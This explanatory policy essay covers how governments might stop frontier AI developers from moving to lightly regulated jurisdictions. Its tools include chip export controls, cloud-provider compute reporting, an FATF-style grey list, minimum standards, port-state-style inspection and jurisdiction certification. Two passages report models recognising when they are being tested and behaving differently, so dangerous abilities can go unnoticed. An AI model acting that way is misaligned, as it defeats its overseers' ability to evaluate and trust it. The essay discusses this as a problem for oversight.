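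The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan later limited sales of the machines that make such chips. Although designed for other purposes, these controls could also be used to stop regulatory arbitrage, because a small host can't train a frontier model without imported chips. A supplier state could grant a licence on condition that the buyer gives inspectors continued access, reports large training runs and isolates dangerous tests.

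The Biden administration came close to this in January 2025, with a rule that capped chip exports to most countries and offered better terms to data centres that met security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, preferring to negotiate with individual buyers. The tool depends heavily on one government, which may care more about selling chips than about what buyers do with them.

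Export controls on weapons technology suggest a partial remedy. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes the "no undercut" policy that members of these regimes follow. If one member refuses to sell missile equipment to a buyer, the others agree not to make the sale. The same promise among chip suppliers would stop a host jurisdiction from turning to a less strict supplier. Smuggling would remain a problem. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

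Governments can also put duties on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. A developer that owns its data centres would have the same duties, so it couldn't avoid them by running its own hardware.

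A provider could do much of this with billing and technical data it already has. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer uses 40% of that capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so the provider would know the run needed attention without reading the customer's code. It would not know what data the customer had used or whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues think that future techniques might let customers prove such things without revealing their secrets. A customer could also divide the run among four providers, each of which would record about 8 × 10²⁴ operations and see nothing unusual. A regulator would have to combine their records to detect the full run.

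The closest precedent is the requirement that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The results are discouraging. A 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Cloud providers have an easier job in one respect, because only a few customers train frontier models, while banks must pick out criminals among billions of payments.

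Heim and colleagues acknowledge that strict duties in one country could drive AI work to places with weaker oversight, and say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. A US executive order had begun to require American providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Malta on the grey list

Governments can also pressure the host itself. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, does this by publishing lists of countries with weak controls. It calls for countermeasures or extra checks against the few countries on its "black list", such as North Korea. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix specific faults and remain under closer monitoring until they do. Evaluators check whether a country has passed the necessary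 laws and whether those laws work in practice.

The FATF put Malta on the grey list in June 2021. It wanted Malta to make sure that companies' records named their true owners, penalise those who filed false information, and use financial intelligence to pursue tax crime. Malta made the changes, inspectors visited to confirm them, and the FATF removed it in June 2022. Other jurisdictions that have courted AI or crypto firms took longer:

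| Jurisdiction | Joined the grey list | Left it |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | February 2021 | October 2023 |
| Malta | June 2021 | June 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | February 2024 |
| Gibraltar | June 2022 | February 2024 |

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can't impose fines, so most of the pressure on a listed country comes from foreign banks. They fear penalties from their own regulators, so they ask more questions about payments from that country or stop handling them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's annual output. For an economy of $35 billion, roughly the size of El Salvador's, that would be about $2.7 billion.

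That estimate comes from emerging and developing economies, so it's a poor guide to Malta, whose economy grew strongly during its year on the list. Countries also tend to be listed when they have other problems that deter investors. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on international bank flows. Governments still work hard to get off the list, so fear of the damage may be enough to motivate them even where the damage is small.

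The grey list improves only what its evaluators measure. A year after leaving it, Malta passed the law that shields its gambling companies from foreign judgments, and it later approved a crypto firm hastily. An AI grey list would need its own agreed standard, evaluators who could judge a regulator's work on models, and private companies with a reason to react to a listing. Chip sellers, cloud providers and insurers could take the role that banks have now if their own governments held them responsible for careless dealings with a listed jurisdiction.

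### Topping up a low standard

A different approach lets the host keep its low standard but removes the benefit to companies of locating there. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a host that taxes it at 5%. The host collects €5 million, and the parent company's home state can collect the other €10 million. The group saves no tax by being there, so the host might as well charge 15% and collect the full €15 million itself. Bermuda, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man have all introduced 15% taxes for large groups since the agreement.

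A home state could do something similar for safety. If a host required two tests before a developer used a powerful model and the home state required six, the home state could insist on the other four wherever the developer worked. The host would then lose little by requiring all six itself, and might earn fees for supervising them. Timing matters more for safety than for tax, however, because a government can still collect unpaid tax two years late, but a test run that late can't undo a disaster that has already happened.

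The minimum tax also shows that the largest home state can weaken an international agreement by objecting to it. The Trump administration rejected the agreement and threatened retaliation. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted American groups from the rules that let other states collect the missing tax, though a host's own 15% tax still applies to them. A minimum safety standard that exempted American developers would not cover most frontier AI development.

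### Inspecting ships under lax flags

Shipping has had a problem with lenient hosts for about a century. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and most owners of those ships live elsewhere. A ship is mainly subject to the safety law of the country whose flag it flies, so an owner could save money by registering in a country with few inspectors.

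Port states responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to share inspection work and records. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can ban a ship that keeps failing inspections. The authorities also rank flags by how often their ships fail, and inspect ships from flags with poor records more often. If an owner saves $50,000 a year by neglecting lifeboats and a five-day detention costs $150,000, neglect loses money on average once the chance of detention is above one in three a year.

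This gave flag states a reason to improve, because good owners don't want a flag that attracts inspectors. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank among the better performers in European inspections. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre calls the result a race to the middle, in which the worst flags improved but few reached the standard of the strictest states. Old tankers carrying sanctioned oil, often under false flags, avoid the system altogether by keeping away from ports that would detain them.

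For AI, a market state could test each foreign model when it goes on sale, and test products more often if they come from hosts with weak supervision. This would be harder than inspecting ships because a model, unlike a ship's equipment, can behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Border inspections would also miss a model that stayed in the host's data centre, just as port inspections miss the tankers.

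### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues combine most of these tools. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each jurisdiction had adopted and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

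Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It can't ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. China and the EU have related rules. Countries that fall short also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials, and the country resolved the concern.

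Such schemes often fail because each state would rather leave punishment to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade limits a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified host would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless governments acted to stop it. They accept that this version would be harder to start. It could also unravel if one of the largest markets left.

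An imaginary island of 80,000 people can show what certification would involve. It has a data centre with 5,000 advanced chips, which an American developer rents, and a dozen small AI companies. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The island passes laws that require licences for three things: training and releasing models above a certain amount of computing, companies that do such training, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre.
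2. It adopts the limits on trade with uncertified places.
3. It asks the organization to monitor the developer and the data centre on its behalf, because it can't afford enough specialists. The island keeps the power to fine them or shut them down.
4. Auditors check how this works in practice. They might ask whether the island has ever refused a licence, and how quickly officials acted when monitors reported a fault.
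5. The organization certifies the island, and returns later to see whether anything has slipped.

El Salvador would fail under its present rules, because its registry exempts suppliers of general-purpose models and its agency has little power to inspect them.

The island would gain access to markets and chips, and to expertise that would cost it far more to build alone. Suppose its AI business brings in £30 million a year, and certification would cost £1 million and drive away firms that bring in £5 million. If the island refused, it would lose the business that depends on certified states, so refusing would cost more if that business exceeded £6 million, a fifth of the total. Most hosts would easily lose more than a fifth of their business by refusing to join a club that included the United States and the EU, but they might not if the club contained only a few middling economies. A host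 that sold mainly to illegal operators would lose little by refusing either.

International monitoring on behalf of small states would be difficult to apply to frontier developers. Trager and colleagues want large states to supervise their own frontier developers, partly so that international inspectors don't learn secrets that could spread dangerous technology. But a frontier developer that rents computers in a small state would bring those secrets with it. The US government would probably object to foreign inspectors in that data centre, and might insist on sending its own. Small companies that build on existing models would be much easier to monitor internationally.

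The import limits would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified model. Restrictions on chips, cloud services and direct sales of AI would be more practical.

### Who writes the rules

Large states could write these standards to suit their own companies. A rule requiring every developer to employ 200 safety specialists would barely affect Google but would put a competitor with 50 staff out of business. The certification proposal had 12 authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, though it doesn't represent their employers' views. The FATF's record supports the suspicion that large states get easier treatment. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying companies' owners. Malta was later put on the grey list partly for the same fault, but the FATF has never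 listed the United States.

Small states also have little say in the FATF. About 40 countries and regional bodies are members, while more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Malta takes part only through a regional body. Trager and colleagues would reserve some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and give others to states without such industries. This would improve on the FATF, though frontier states could still threaten to leave if they lost a vote. A small host would have some protection against a politically motivated decision if every refusal required published reasons and could be appealed to people from outside the states involved.

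Defenders of small jurisdictions also object that common rules would end useful experiments. A minimum standard would still allow much of this experimentation, because jurisdictions could exceed the standard or meet it in their own way. For example, a standard might require that independent testers examine a model before its developer connects it to the internet, and that officials be able to stop it. One host could employ the testers itself, another could make developers pay for them, and a third could add a public report. Other governments could compare the results. Utah's prescription trial and Singapore's test methods would be unaffected, since neither involves training a frontier model.

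A minimum standard would stop states from experimenting with weaker rules, as it should for risks that cross borders. The greater danger is that every state could adopt the same mistake. If the standard relied on a test that models had learned to recognise, every certified state would approve unsafe models. The organization would have to revise its tests often and let members use better ones before the other members agreed to them.

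### How far governments have got

No international body certifies how jurisdictions regulate frontier AI, and no state makes access to its market depend on such a certificate. Governments have cooperated most on evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, nominated experts to advise on the report by Bengio and colleagues. The published list doesn't include the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations.

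Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could give small states some of the expertise they lack.

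The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In a briefing that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. An international standard could still require isolation, outside testing and a way to stop a model, but passing it wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

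The announcement doesn't mention trade limits or any other penalty for a country that ignores the compact. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting protects Britain from losing developers to less strict countries, but it means asking other countries to accept duties that Britain hasn't yet imposed on anyone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China on board.

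Those two countries agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed common rules for third countries that host developers.

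Washington's position may change because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal AI standard and closer ties to Europe, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. A federal standard that covered training and internal use would limit arbitrage more than most agreements with small host jurisdictions, because it could apply to American developers in any of those jurisdictions.

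El Salvador and the Isle of Man have no seats in the G20, so its members would still need a way to extend any agreement to them. Britain has an unusual advantage because it is responsible for the foreign relations of the Isle of Man, Gibraltar, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Its influence has worked slowly, however. In 2018 Parliament told ministers to make the overseas territories, which do not include the Isle of Man, open public registers of company owners by the end of 2020, but several missed the deadline by years.
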